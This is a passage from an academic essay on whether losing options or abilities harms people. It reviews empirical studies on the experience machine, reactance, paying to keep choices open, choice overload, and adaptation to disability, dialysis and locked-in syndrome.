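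People who care about reality may care about being able to act, and two of Weijers's experiments help to test this. In an earlier version of Boris's story, people in the machine really made their own decisions. In the later version, they only felt as if they did. About 60 per cent of 124 participants chose the machine in the earlier version, and about 55 per cent chose it in the later one. Each version had different participants and the gap could easily be due to chance, but it should have been much larger if people mainly minded losing the ability to decide for themselves.

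Hindriks and Douven tested an experience pill, which changes how people feel without replacing the world around them. Someone who takes it can still see her friends and finish her novel. The pill was much more popular than the experience machine, as an option-based account would predict. Desire theorists and objectivists would predict the same, because the pill lets people get what they want and achieve things. Familiarity may also have played a part, since people are more used to pills than to tanks with electrodes. Nearly half of the participants refused even the pill, perhaps because they wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, and the loss of options does not obviously explain their refusal.

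The loss of relationships seems to explain more. Weijers offered 140 people a machine in which they would meet only simulated versions of their friends and family, and 42 per cent chose it. He told another 101 people that their friends and family had already entered machines and were out of reach, and 68 per cent of them chose it. The second group had fewer worthwhile things left to do in reality, so attainable value can explain the difference. But this explanation depends on people valuing the company of their friends and family, which desire theory and objectivism explain without referring to options.

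### Whose life to save

The mix of years, options and plans that a person loses by dying depends on their age. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a flu drug and three dangerously ill patients: an infant, a ten-year-old and a 35-year-old. According to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, the psychologist Justin Landy found that most people would save the ten-year-old. The preference was strongest for children between nine and twelve.

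Someone who counted lost years or possible futures would save the infant. Someone who counted interrupted plans would probably save the 35-year-old, who is likely to have more of them. The ten-year-old does not come first by any of these measures.

McMahan's measure could produce this pattern, because it discounts lost years when the victim's ties to them are weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three patients would have lived another 80, 70 and 45 years, and that the strengths of their ties to those years are 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The discounted losses are 80 × 0.1 = 8, 70 × 0.8 = 56 and 45 × 1 = 45, so the ten-year-old loses most. Joseph Millum likewise holds that death is usually less bad for a very young child than for an older child or young adult. Attainable value gives a similar pattern only if it is limited to the goals each patient has now.

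People's reasons matched these calculations less closely. In *Valuing different human lives* (2014), Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin asked participants to think aloud while they chose. Those who favoured older children over younger ones seemed to do so because other people had invested more in them, their social relationships were more developed, and they understood death better. Goodwin and Landy then varied these features separately, and each affected how much people valued a life. Meaningful social relationships best explained the preference for older children.

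A child would have gone on enjoying her friendships, which partly supports the deprivation account. But a child with many friends also leaves more people to grieve, and their grief is not a harm to her. Investment concerns effort that her death would waste, which resembles Burri's explanation of why Sally's death was bad. A child who understands death may also fear it more, and fear is a feeling. Participants may have cared about lost options as well, but none of these reasons measures what the child could have gone on to do.

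In *Who would you save?*, 253 children aged five to ten and their mothers chose whom to save from pairs of people who differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children did not treat all lives as equal, and older children were more likely to save the younger person. The researchers think that children gradually learn that old people have less time left. This explanation fits the idea that people judge harm by years lost better than the idea that they judge it by plans interrupted. It also fits the idea that they judge harm by options lost, because someone with more time can do more.

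People do not always think that more years make a life better. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found what they called the James Dean effect, after the film star who died young. As Bronsteen and colleagues describe it, people rated a life that ended suddenly while it was going very well above the same kind of life with some mildly pleasant years added. Those years would contain more pleasure and more options, so the ratings are evidence against the idea that people judge a life by its total of either one. But participants were judging the quality of a whole life, and they might still have said that dying early harmed the person.

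Choices about whom to save are also limited as evidence about harm. Goodwin and Landy found that an individual's age made less difference to people's judgments about the right not to be harmed or killed than to their judgments about the right to be saved. Someone who would give the drug to a ten-year-old may therefore think that killing the infant or the 35-year-old is almost as wrong as killing the ten-year-old.

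## What people give up to keep their options open

People give up nothing when they say whose life is going badly or who should get the last dose of a drug. Economists and psychologists have also run experiments in which people lose money by keeping an option open or keeping a decision for themselves. But most options are useful, and a traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket may simply think her plans will change. The most informative experiments therefore make the option useless or measure its usefulness separately.

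People may give something up to keep an option without seeing its loss as a harm. For example, diners pay for dessert but would rarely say that a restaurant had harmed them by running out of it.

### Anger at losing a freedom

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people feel reactance, an urge to restore their freedom, when someone threatens it or takes it away. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research since then. In Brehm's theory, people have a freedom only if they know about it and feel able to exercise it. Mara therefore couldn't feel reactance about the job she had never heard of, which fits the idea that this job was never really open to her.

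Brehm also expected more reactance when nothing else could meet the same need. Taking bread from someone with an empty cupboard should anger her more than taking it from someone with plenty of other food. Attainable value leads to the same prediction, because someone with a full cupboard can still eat well. Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested this prediction. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, similarly argue that people resist less if they have another way to reach the same goal. In one experiment they describe, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when they had a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment tried to change people's minds and did not restrict anyone.

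Reactance can make people act against their own interests. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of American college students who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them too young to buy alcohol. In Germany and the United States, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found in *Vaccination policy reactance* that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine. Going by their stated intentions, these people would forgo protection against flu because of a rule about COVID-19.

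It is less clear that they were reacting to a loss of ability. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, which rudeness also provokes. In a common experiment, some participants read a health message with words such as "must" and "should", and others read one with "perhaps" and "maybe". The forceful message provokes more reactance, although someone who reads one about alcohol can still drink as much as before. Perry's interest in dignity explains this at least as well as an interest in options.

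Reactance may also fade while the restriction remains. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) examined measures such as car bans and vaccination mandates, using survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with another 4,629. Reactance was stronger when a policy was planned than when it was in force. Beforehand, people thought more about their own losses and less about what society would gain. A car ban prevents the same journeys in its second year as in its first, so how angry people are is a poor measure of how much ability they have lost.

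### Doors that disappear

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people would pay to keep options that were worth nothing to them. Their computer game had three doors, each leading to a room. Each click inside a room won or lost the player a few cents, and the amount varied. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. Players had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, and kept the money they made.

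For some players, all three doors stayed open throughout. For others, each click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently. In the first experiment, every room paid an average of 3 cents per click, so a player who knew this would have chosen one room and stayed there.

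| Version of the game | Average moves, doors stay open | Average moves, doors can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Players have to discover what each room pays | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Players practise first, and some pay 3 cents per move | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| One room pays more than the others | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| One room pays more, and a vanished door comes back free | – | 10.4 |

The extra moves lowered players' earnings. In the first experiment, players whose doors could vanish earned 14 per cent less than they would have by staying in one room, while players whose doors stayed open earned 8 per cent less. Some of this exploration was sensible, because nobody had told the players what the rooms paid.

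Shin and Ariely therefore ran a second experiment in which some players practised beforehand and others learned that all the rooms paid the same on average. Neither the practice nor the information significantly reduced the effect of the threat. Players facing the threat were also more likely to leave a room, click once in another and come straight back, which took three clicks and gave them very little information. They gave up their least favourite room at about the 27th of their 50 clicks, whereas players without the threat gave up theirs at about the tenth.

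People might do this because they like flexibility or because they hate losing an option. To find out which, Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a vanished door by pressing a button. When this was free, players could still enter a room after its door vanished. Yet they moved between rooms almost as often as players who could lose a door permanently, and significantly more often than players whose doors never shrank. Charging 6 or 30 cents to bring a door back made no clear difference. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss mattered more than flexibility. But with 91 people divided among five versions of the game, they could easily have missed a modest effect of flexibility.

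This experiment is hard to explain under any version of the option-based account. A door that reopens for free reduces neither room nor attainable value, so players spent money to prevent something that is not a loss under that account. They seem to have disliked doors closing, but Shin and Ariely inferred this from their clicks and did not ask whether a closed door had harmed them.

The attraction of disappearing options may start early in life. In *The effect of limited availability on children's consumption, engagement, and choice behavior*, Maimaran and Salant (2019) found that four- and five-year-olds ate relatively more of a food they liked less when the amount was limited, even though the limit didn't make the food any more useful.

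### Paying to decide for yourself

A manager may keep a decision because she expects to make it better than her assistant would. To rule out this motive in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had to measure how much people would give up to keep a decision that they expected someone else to make at least as well.

In one experiment, a player could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or let a second player make both choices. More effort made the project more likely to succeed. The first player stated the minimum effort the second player would have to put in for her to hand over control. At exactly that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

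The researchers then turned both situations into lotteries with the same odds and payments, but no decisions for either player. They asked how much each lottery was worth to her. Suppose she valued the lottery based on keeping control at 10 and the one based on giving it up at 12. She had treated keeping control and giving it up as equally good, so being in charge must have been worth 2 to her. Because she valued both lotteries herself, her attitude to risk cannot explain the difference. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond any practical benefit.

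In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose between winning money if they answered a quiz question correctly and winning it if a partner answered a different question correctly. Because people tend to overrate themselves, the researchers separately asked participants to estimate their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. Participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had always followed their estimates, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

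According to an earlier version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer before they knew they would have to bet. When they chose, they saw only their two estimates, and the prize was always 20 dollars. Someone who gave herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent therefore had to give up 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar in expected winnings to bet on herself.

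The gap was smaller in that version, where participants bet on themselves in 59.9 per cent of choices and their estimates predicted 56.3 per cent. By the researchers' cautious count, 18 of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule would pay for control, six would pay to avoid it, and 45 would do neither. But 26 of those 45 faced choices in which their two estimates were equal, so control cost them nothing, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves every time. Giving participants more information about their partners did not clearly reduce the average premium, so people were probably not just avoiding a bet they knew less about.

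The premium is real, but it does not measure the value of having more options, because participants made the choice themselves and took the quiz whichever way they bet. Those who bet on themselves gained the chance to win through their own effort but were less likely to win. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated independence from other people, power, and self-reliance as possible motives. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance explained this significantly. This resembles Demirli's climber, who wants to reach the summit herself.

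People will sometimes settle for very little control. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict outcomes far better than they can unless they can slightly adjust the predictions. Adjusting them hardly changes what people can achieve and could make the predictions worse, but it lets people feel that the result is partly theirs.

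### Players who prefer useful objects

People also seek out new options without anyone paying them to. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game with no prizes. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two objects at a time to try to make a new one. For example, fire and earth make lava. Some of the game's 720 objects are much more useful than others. A human can lead to 83 further objects, but an alien leads only to a UFO.

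The researchers used the number of further objects as a simple measure of empowerment, meaning how much a player's actions can influence what happens later. To see whether players sought empowerment, they compared each combination a player tried with one the player could have tried but did not. The chosen combinations tended to offer more empowerment. They also tended to use objects the player had used less often, but this effect was smaller (0.22, against 0.38 for empowerment).

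Players might only have been looking for combinations that worked, since a failed combination produces nothing. To check this, the researchers compared successful combinations only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures. A small preference for empowerment remained. The preference disappeared when they gave 98 people a version with the same kind of rules but with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, so that nobody could guess what an object might lead to.

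Brändle and colleagues call the drive for empowerment intrinsic because the online players received no reward. But the goal of the game is to make new objects, and an object that leads to 83 others helps with that. The results show that people can recognise and look for options that lead to more options, which Feinberg called fecund, but not that they value such options apart from what they hope to do with them. Players also never lose an object, so the game cannot show how they would feel about losing one.

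### When having a choice makes people feel worse

People don't always benefit from having more options, and a larger selection can put them off choosing at all. Psychologists call this choice overload. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store and offered shoppers either six or 24 kinds of jam. The larger selection attracted more people, but only about 3 per cent of those who stopped at it bought a jar, compared with about 30 per cent of those who stopped at the smaller one.

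Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though the results varied widely. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) found that large selections were more likely to cause it when the options were hard to compare, the decision was difficult, or people did not know what they wanted. *Eternal Quest for the Best* (Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar, 2013) found that people who saw their options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, than people who saw them all at once.

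A shopper offered 24 jams can buy any that she would have found in a smaller selection of six, so her attainable value is at least as high. If she leaves with nothing because she can't decide, she gets less than she could have. Choice overload, where it occurs, is therefore a reason to distinguish what people can get from what they do get, but it does not show that people would mind if the store removed most of the jams.

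Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, showed more directly that people can want an option that makes them less happy. Students on a photography course made two prints and chose one to keep. Some could swap it for the other over the following days, while the rest had to make a final choice. Students who could not swap liked their print more. Other students did not foresee this, and most preferred a version of the course that allowed swaps. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of an outcome once they know they cannot change it.

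Taking away the option to swap would have benefited these students if welfare depends on how people feel, but harmed them if it depends on what options they have. Their preference for having the option does not settle which view is right, because it rested partly on a mistaken forecast of how they would feel. If a student knew that being able to swap tends to make people feel worse and still wanted the option, that would be better evidence that she valued the option itself.

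Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied a much harder decision in *Tragic Choices*. They interviewed parents in France and the United States whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. Doctors usually made the decision in France, while parents usually made it in the United States. The American parents tended to report more guilt and more lasting distress about what might have happened, but they were reluctant to say that someone else should have decided.

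French and American parents also have different expectations of doctors, so the two groups differed in more than who decided. But participants who only imagined such a case showed a similar pattern. Those who imagined making the decision themselves felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, yet they were still unwilling to give up the decision.

These parents resemble Velleman's patient, who could no longer stay alive without choosing to. Having the choice hurt them, but they may have thought that deciding for their child was part of being a parent. A parent who thought so could say that a doctor who took the decision away had wronged her, even if she would have suffered less as a result. Researchers would have to ask her whether she would also call it a harm, because they cannot infer that from what people choose or how they feel.

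### Options compared with happiness

Surveys can ask people to weigh having options against other good things. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot (2014) listed more than a hundred aspects of well-being and had about 4,600 people in the United States choose between pairs of situations, such as one with a little more of one aspect and one with a little more of another. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much people valued an improvement in each aspect compared with the same improvement in the others.

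The aspects of life people valued most included freedom and having many options to choose from, along with happiness, satisfaction with life, health, security, family and living by one's values. People who cared only about happiness would have given freedom no weight of its own. People would also have had little reason to choose more happiness if they cared only about what they could do, unless they expected happiness to help them do other things.

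The survey cannot fully separate how much people value options in themselves from how much they value what those options lead to. A respondent who chooses a life with more options may be picturing the better job or marriage she would find among them, even if neither is in the question. Participants in the experiment on Nozick's machine ignored the terms of the story often enough to make this a serious worry. The choices were also about improvements, and someone who would give up a little happiness for more options may not feel harmed if she never gets them.

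Health economists have gone further and built a measure of capability that they can use to compare treatments. The version for adults, ICECAP-A, draws on Sen's work and covers five things:

- feeling settled and secure,
- having love, friendship and support,
- being independent,
- achieving and making progress,
- having enjoyment and pleasure.

The ICECAP-A questionnaire covers love and friendship, security, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. For each area, people choose one of four statements about what they are able to have or do. To decide how much each answer should count, Terry Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Scoring the ICECAP-A Capability Instrument*, showed members of the British public descriptions of people's lives and asked them to pick the best and worst thing in each. A person with full capability in all five areas scores 1. Love and friendship contribute 0.228 of that,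 security 0.222, independence 0.188, and achievement and enjoyment 0.181 each.

Independence and achievement are closest to ability in the narrow sense, and together they make up only 0.369 of the total. Most of the rest concerns love, security and pleasure. A defender of the option-based account could reply that the questionnaire words all five as abilities, since the enjoyment item is about how much enjoyment people can have rather than how much they do have. But probably not everyone notices the difference. Someone choosing the worst thing in another person's life might pick "cannot have any enjoyment and pleasure" because she imagines a miserable person, not one who has lost an option.

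## What people report after losing abilities

People who have never lost an ability may overestimate the misery it causes, but people with lasting disabilities can report how they feel. If their mood recovers as they adapt, measuring welfare by feelings implies that the harm is fading, while counting the options open to them implies that it is as great as ever.

The researchers mostly asked about mood and satisfaction, so these reports don't directly show what people mean by harm. But someone who would still sacrifice a great deal to regain a lost ability after their mood has recovered probably cares about something besides feelings.

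### From accident victims to national surveys

In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared people with paralysing injuries, lottery winners and a control group. As the economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, the accident victims were less satisfied with life than the controls by a statistically significant margin, although many later writers cited the study as finding that paralysed people are as happy as everyone else. The lottery winners were more satisfied than the controls, but that difference was not statistically significant. The samples were tiny. The researchers also compared different people at a single time, so they could not observe anyone's recovery.

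Panel surveys, which interview the same people year after year, are much better for this purpose. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British one in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. The researchers counted people as disabled if their condition kept them from working. Among 61 people with five consecutive years of answers, average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened, and 4.1 two years later.

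Oswald and Powdthavee then estimated the effect on a larger sample, allowing for income and other circumstances. They classed disabled people as moderately disabled if they could still do housework, climb stairs, dress and walk for ten minutes. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points at first, but by only about 0.2 for someone disabled throughout the previous three years. For severe disability, the loss shrank from 0.6 points to 0.4. People therefore regained about half of the satisfaction they lost to moderate disability and about a third of what they lost to severe disability. These estimates were higher for people who had taken part in every year of the survey.

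The psychologist Richard Lucas had studied disability in the same British survey and a German one, and found large drops in happiness followed by little adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee think their results differ from his mainly because of the statistical methods. They compared each person's satisfaction at different times, whereas Lucas also drew on differences between people. When they used a method closer to his, they found no adaptation either. Their preferred method seems more suitable, because the people who became disabled were less satisfied than average beforehand. Pagán-Rodríguez (2011), in *Onset of disability and life satisfaction*, used a similar method on German men of working age and concluded that their satisfaction returned with time.

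*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people in the United Kingdom who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and ratings of their own health fell sharply, then partly recovered, but life satisfaction recovered more. Many of these people apparently became more content without coming to think that their health was good again.

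Most people who lose an important ability seem to stay somewhat less satisfied for years, which is a harm under both the option-based account and the welfare account. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need to study people who have lost abilities but feel about as good as everyone else.

### A week of moods on dialysis

People on dialysis for kidney failure typically spend about three hours attached to a blood-filtering machine three times a week, and they have to follow a strict diet. In a 1978 survey, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed that it would be 0.39. Either group could have been wrong. The patients might have been hiding how bad they felt, or remembering their good moments better than their bad ones.

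Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid both problems by asking people how they felt at that moment. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and to 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, the computers beeped at random times during the day, and participants rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Participants also estimated how they would feel in other circumstances.

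| Mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for a typical week, made afterwards | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The healthy people expected dialysis to make them unhappy on average, but the patients were in fairly good moods. The small difference between the groups' actual moods was not statistically significant, although the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.23 or more. The patients were also mistaken in thinking they would have been much happier without kidney disease, since their estimate was well above the healthy people's actual average mood.

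Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part, so the patients in the study might have been unusually cheerful. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a short questionnaire to many of those who declined, and these patients' average mood was 0.74, almost the same as the participants'.

Dialysis takes away less than healthy people may think. Patients can usually work, exercise and see friends, and can read or watch television during treatment. A defender of the option-based account could say that the patients' moods were nearly normal because they could still do most of what they wanted. That explanation would be harder to defend for people who can barely move.

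### Locked-in syndrome and the disability paradox

Many people with serious, lasting disabilities say their lives are good, while outsiders assume the opposite. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger named this puzzle the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox* (1999), and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent.

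Locked-in syndrome, an extreme case of lost ability, usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their arms and legs. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Some later regain a little movement or speech, but nearly all still depend on others for everyday care.

In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French association for patients with locked-in syndrome to rate their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known, to +5, as good as the best period before the syndrome. The researchers anchored the scale to each patient's own life to discourage comparisons with other patients. Of the 65 people whose answers they analysed, 47 gave ratings of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

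However, the researchers had invited 168 people, of whom 77 did not reply and 26 left out answers needed for the analysis. The 47 people with ratings of zero or above are 72 per cent of those analysed but only 28 per cent of those invited. If everyone missing had also given a rating of zero or above, the share of those invited would have been 89 per cent. Bruno and colleagues suspect that the people who didn't reply may have had the worst lives. Those with incomplete answers also reported more physical pain than those in the analysis. Patients needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have made them less likely to complain.

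Pain may matter as well as lost abilities. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 participants reported pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. An analysis that leaves out people in pain will underestimate suffering, even if it describes lost abilities accurately.

Patients' happiness was also related to which abilities they kept or regained. Those who had not recovered any speech were more likely to be unhappy, and so were those dissatisfied with how they could get around or spend their leisure time. Speech is one of the most fecund abilities, in Feinberg's sense of leading to other options. But it also lets people joke with their families and complain when something hurts, so its value could just as easily come from feelings.

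Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. This may be because people adapt over several years, or because unhappy patients die sooner and drop out of the comparison. Following the same people over time is a better way to detect adaptation, and Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) did this for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. According to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 per cent of 39 patients had a stable or better quality of life at the end, and the severity of their physical handicap at the start did not predict this. But this method still leaves out anyone who died or stopped taking part.

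Even if many people with locked-in syndrome are happy, they may not be satisfied with what has happened to them. Only half of the happy patients in Bruno and colleagues' survey wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and the researchers admit that this makes their happiness harder to interpret. Patients who refused may have worried about further brain damage or about burdening their families, so their refusal doesn't show that they were secretly miserable. But it does suggest that a rating of present happiness leaves out something they considered when thinking about their future.

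### Giving up years of life to regain an ability

Health economists often measure how bad a condition is by asking how much life people would give up to be rid of it. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe asking this of patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes from the bowel into a bag. Asked to imagine they had ten years left, the median patient would give up 18 months to live the rest with a normal bowel, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. They also cite a 1976 study in which many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

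Loewenstein and Ubel think that giving up 18 of 120 months to live without a colostomy need not be a mistake, even if a month feels equally good with or without one. They argue that people care about their "opportunity range" even if they can be happy with a narrow one, and they connect this to Sen's and Nussbaum's work on capabilities. If only feelings mattered, and life were worth living either way, the trade would be a mistake, because 102 months would contain less happiness than 120. This is some of the strongest evidence for the option-based account, because people who know the condition well are prepared to give up time they expect to enjoy in return for a lost ability.

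But patients may be giving up years of life for happiness that they wrongly expect to gain. The dialysis patients in Riis and colleagues' study estimated their typical mood at 0.61 and thought it would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill. If we treat zero on the scale as the point where life adds nothing, a patient who believed these estimates and cared only about total happiness would accept a healthy life 0.61 ÷ 1.16 = 0.53 times as long. She would give up 47 per cent of her remaining years even though she placed no value on kidney function itself.

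Even a small difference in actual mood could justify accepting a considerably shorter life. The patients' average mood during the week was 0.70, and the healthy people's was 0.83. On the same assumptions, a patient who correctly predicted that change would accept a life 16 per cent shorter (0.70 ÷ 0.83 = 0.84). The colostomy patients offered 15 per cent. They had a different condition, so the match may be a coincidence, but moods described as "similar" may still differ enough for feelings to explain the choice.

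Loewenstein and Ubel report an experiment that makes this explanation less likely. In an earlier study, people thought about good and bad events in their own lives and how their feelings about them had changed over time. Afterwards they gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or a below-the-knee amputation. In the later experiment, the same exercise did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, colostomy or chronic pain.

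If people wanted to avoid disability only because they expected it to make them unhappy, correcting that expectation should have made them less willing to give up years of life to avoid it. The participants may have wanted to keep their abilities even if losing them would not make them sad. However, the exercise may have corrected only part of their mistake, and it made no difference to what they would give up to avoid chronic pain, which mainly affects how people feel. The choices were also hypothetical, and people who answer quickly may say they would give up "a year or two" to avoid any serious condition without working out what that time is worth to them.

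Loewenstein and Ubel describe another experiment, which compared pain relief with having more control. Participants read about a patient's last month in intensive care and said how much shorter a life they would accept in return for a better final month. The researchers improved one thing at a time: pain, control over daily surroundings, a say in treatment, or support for the family. The median sacrifice for each was between 7.2 and 7.7 months, so people were willing to give up about as much time for control as for less pain. On the narrow reading, which leaves pain out, they should have given up time for pain relief only if it let the patient do more. On a welfare account based on feelings, they should have given up time for control only if it made the patient or someone else feel better. Giving up seven months to improve one seems excessive on either view, unless people care about how a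 life ends as well as how each month of it goes.

### Why patients and other people give different ratings

Patients may rate their lives highly because they have changed what they mean by the numbers. Someone who has spent months in hospital might now call an ordinary day at home a 9 instead of a 7. Loewenstein and Ubel found that people sometimes shift their standards this way. Older people, for example, seem to mean something less demanding by "perfect health" than younger people do.

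To test whether patients gave high ratings because they had become more generous with the numbers, the researchers asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate one of these diseases. Participants first rated 26 other circumstances from 0 to 100, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If patients had become more generous, they should have rated these circumstances higher too, but they did not. They also ranked their own disease as less bad relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did. Giving every circumstance a higher number could not explain this difference.

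Patients might also exaggerate their happiness to please the people who treat them. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. Half believed the call came from their clinic, and half believed it came from university researchers with no interest in the disease. Both groups reported about the same satisfaction with life. This rules out exaggeration to please the clinic, but some people may exaggerate their happiness to any stranger who calls.

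Having lived with a condition does not by itself remove the gap between current patients' ratings of it and other people's. *Misremembering colostomies?* compared 95 people with colostomies, 100 people whose colostomies surgeons had reversed, and 567 members of the public. The former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. They may have remembered the worst weeks and forgotten how much they had adapted. If so, a former patient who says that losing the ability was terrible is no more reliable than a healthy person who imagines it.

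It is also possible that neither group is mistaken. *It must be awful for them* suggests that people judge a health condition from a reference point, usually their current condition. A healthy person thinks about what she would lose with a colostomy, while a current patient thinks about what she would gain without one. Former patients have regained something they could lose again. This explanation fits an option-based account with a past baseline, since losing an ability would seem most harmful to someone who still had it. But it fits a welfare account equally well if people fear losing a good life rather than a set of options.

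### When people change their goals

People who cannot regain an ability may come to want other things. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happiest people with locked-in syndrome have reordered their needs and values, while the unhappiest cannot give up their old ones. They did not test this, but it would explain why satisfaction tends to recover slowly.

New goals can restore the best value a person can attain without restoring any lost options. Suppose a roofer values roofing at 10 and drawing up building plans at 6. A fall leaves him unable to climb, so his best attainable value drops from 10 to 6. A few years later he has become absorbed in the plans and values them at 9, so his loss is only 1. If he comes to value them at 10, he has lost nothing on this measure, even though he still can't climb a ladder.

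Attainable value can therefore explain both why people recover and why they would still pay to be cured. If the roofer values the plans at 9 and would still value roofing at 10, he has a reason to want his old ability back even if he is in a good mood, but if he values the plans at 10, he has no such reason unless he might change his mind later. Counting options would give him the same loss every year, which seems wrong to anyone who thinks he has built a new life. But ignoring the loss once he has new goals raises the problem of adaptive preferences again, because people can come to accept losses that nobody should have imposed on them.

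The prospect of a cure may make it harder to adopt new goals. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people with permanent and potentially reversible colostomies for six months, starting a week after the operation. As they expected, the patients with permanent colostomies adapted more fully and became happier. A patient with a reversible colostomy has more options and a better chance of getting her old life back, so any measure based on what she can achieve should rate her as better off. Like Gilbert and Ebert's students who could swap their photographs, she may be less content because her situation could still change. It would be strange to conclude that a surgeon who ruled out reversal had done her a favour. Most patients would presumably object, and their objection would be better evidence than their mood of whether they valued the option.

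Unlike these explanations, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *The Minority Body* (2016), denies that patients' happiness is much of a puzzle. She argues that a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make their life worse overall. It can still be bad in particular ways, such as keeping a deaf person from hearing music, and it can be bad overall when combined with other circumstances, including prejudice. But Barnes thinks most people's lives lack many good things, and that missing some of them need not make a life worse than others. She also argues that we should believe disabled people who say they are glad to be as they are, and that anyone who dismisses their testimony as adaptation needs a reason that would not equally discredit other people's satisfaction with their own lives.

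The surveys only partly support Barnes. Many disabled people report good lives, but on average satisfaction falls a lot after someone becomes disabled and often does not fully recover. Barnes can attribute some of the lasting fall to lost work, inaccessible buildings and how other people behave, none of which follows from the disability alone. It is less clear how she would explain the colostomy patients' willingness to give up 18 months. They might be trying to escape embarrassment or stigma, or a colostomy might be more like an illness than the disabilities she has in mind.

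If Barnes is right, lacking an ability is not necessarily a harm, which is a problem for a definition of harm that simply counts abilities. She still does not think it is acceptable to disable people, because losing an ability can be painful and disruptive even if life is just as good afterwards, and nobody may force such a change on another person without a good reason. Neither a woman born deaf nor a violinist who goes deaf at 40 can hear, but only the violinist has to give up a career and learn a new language in middle age.

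## What courts compensate when abilities or liberty are lost

A violinist who goes deaf through someone else's negligence can sue, and a court then has to decide how much money to award for her loss, even if she has since built a life she likes. Judges hear both sides of such claims, give written reasons and try to treat similar cases alike, so their decisions are more considered than most answers people give to a vignette.

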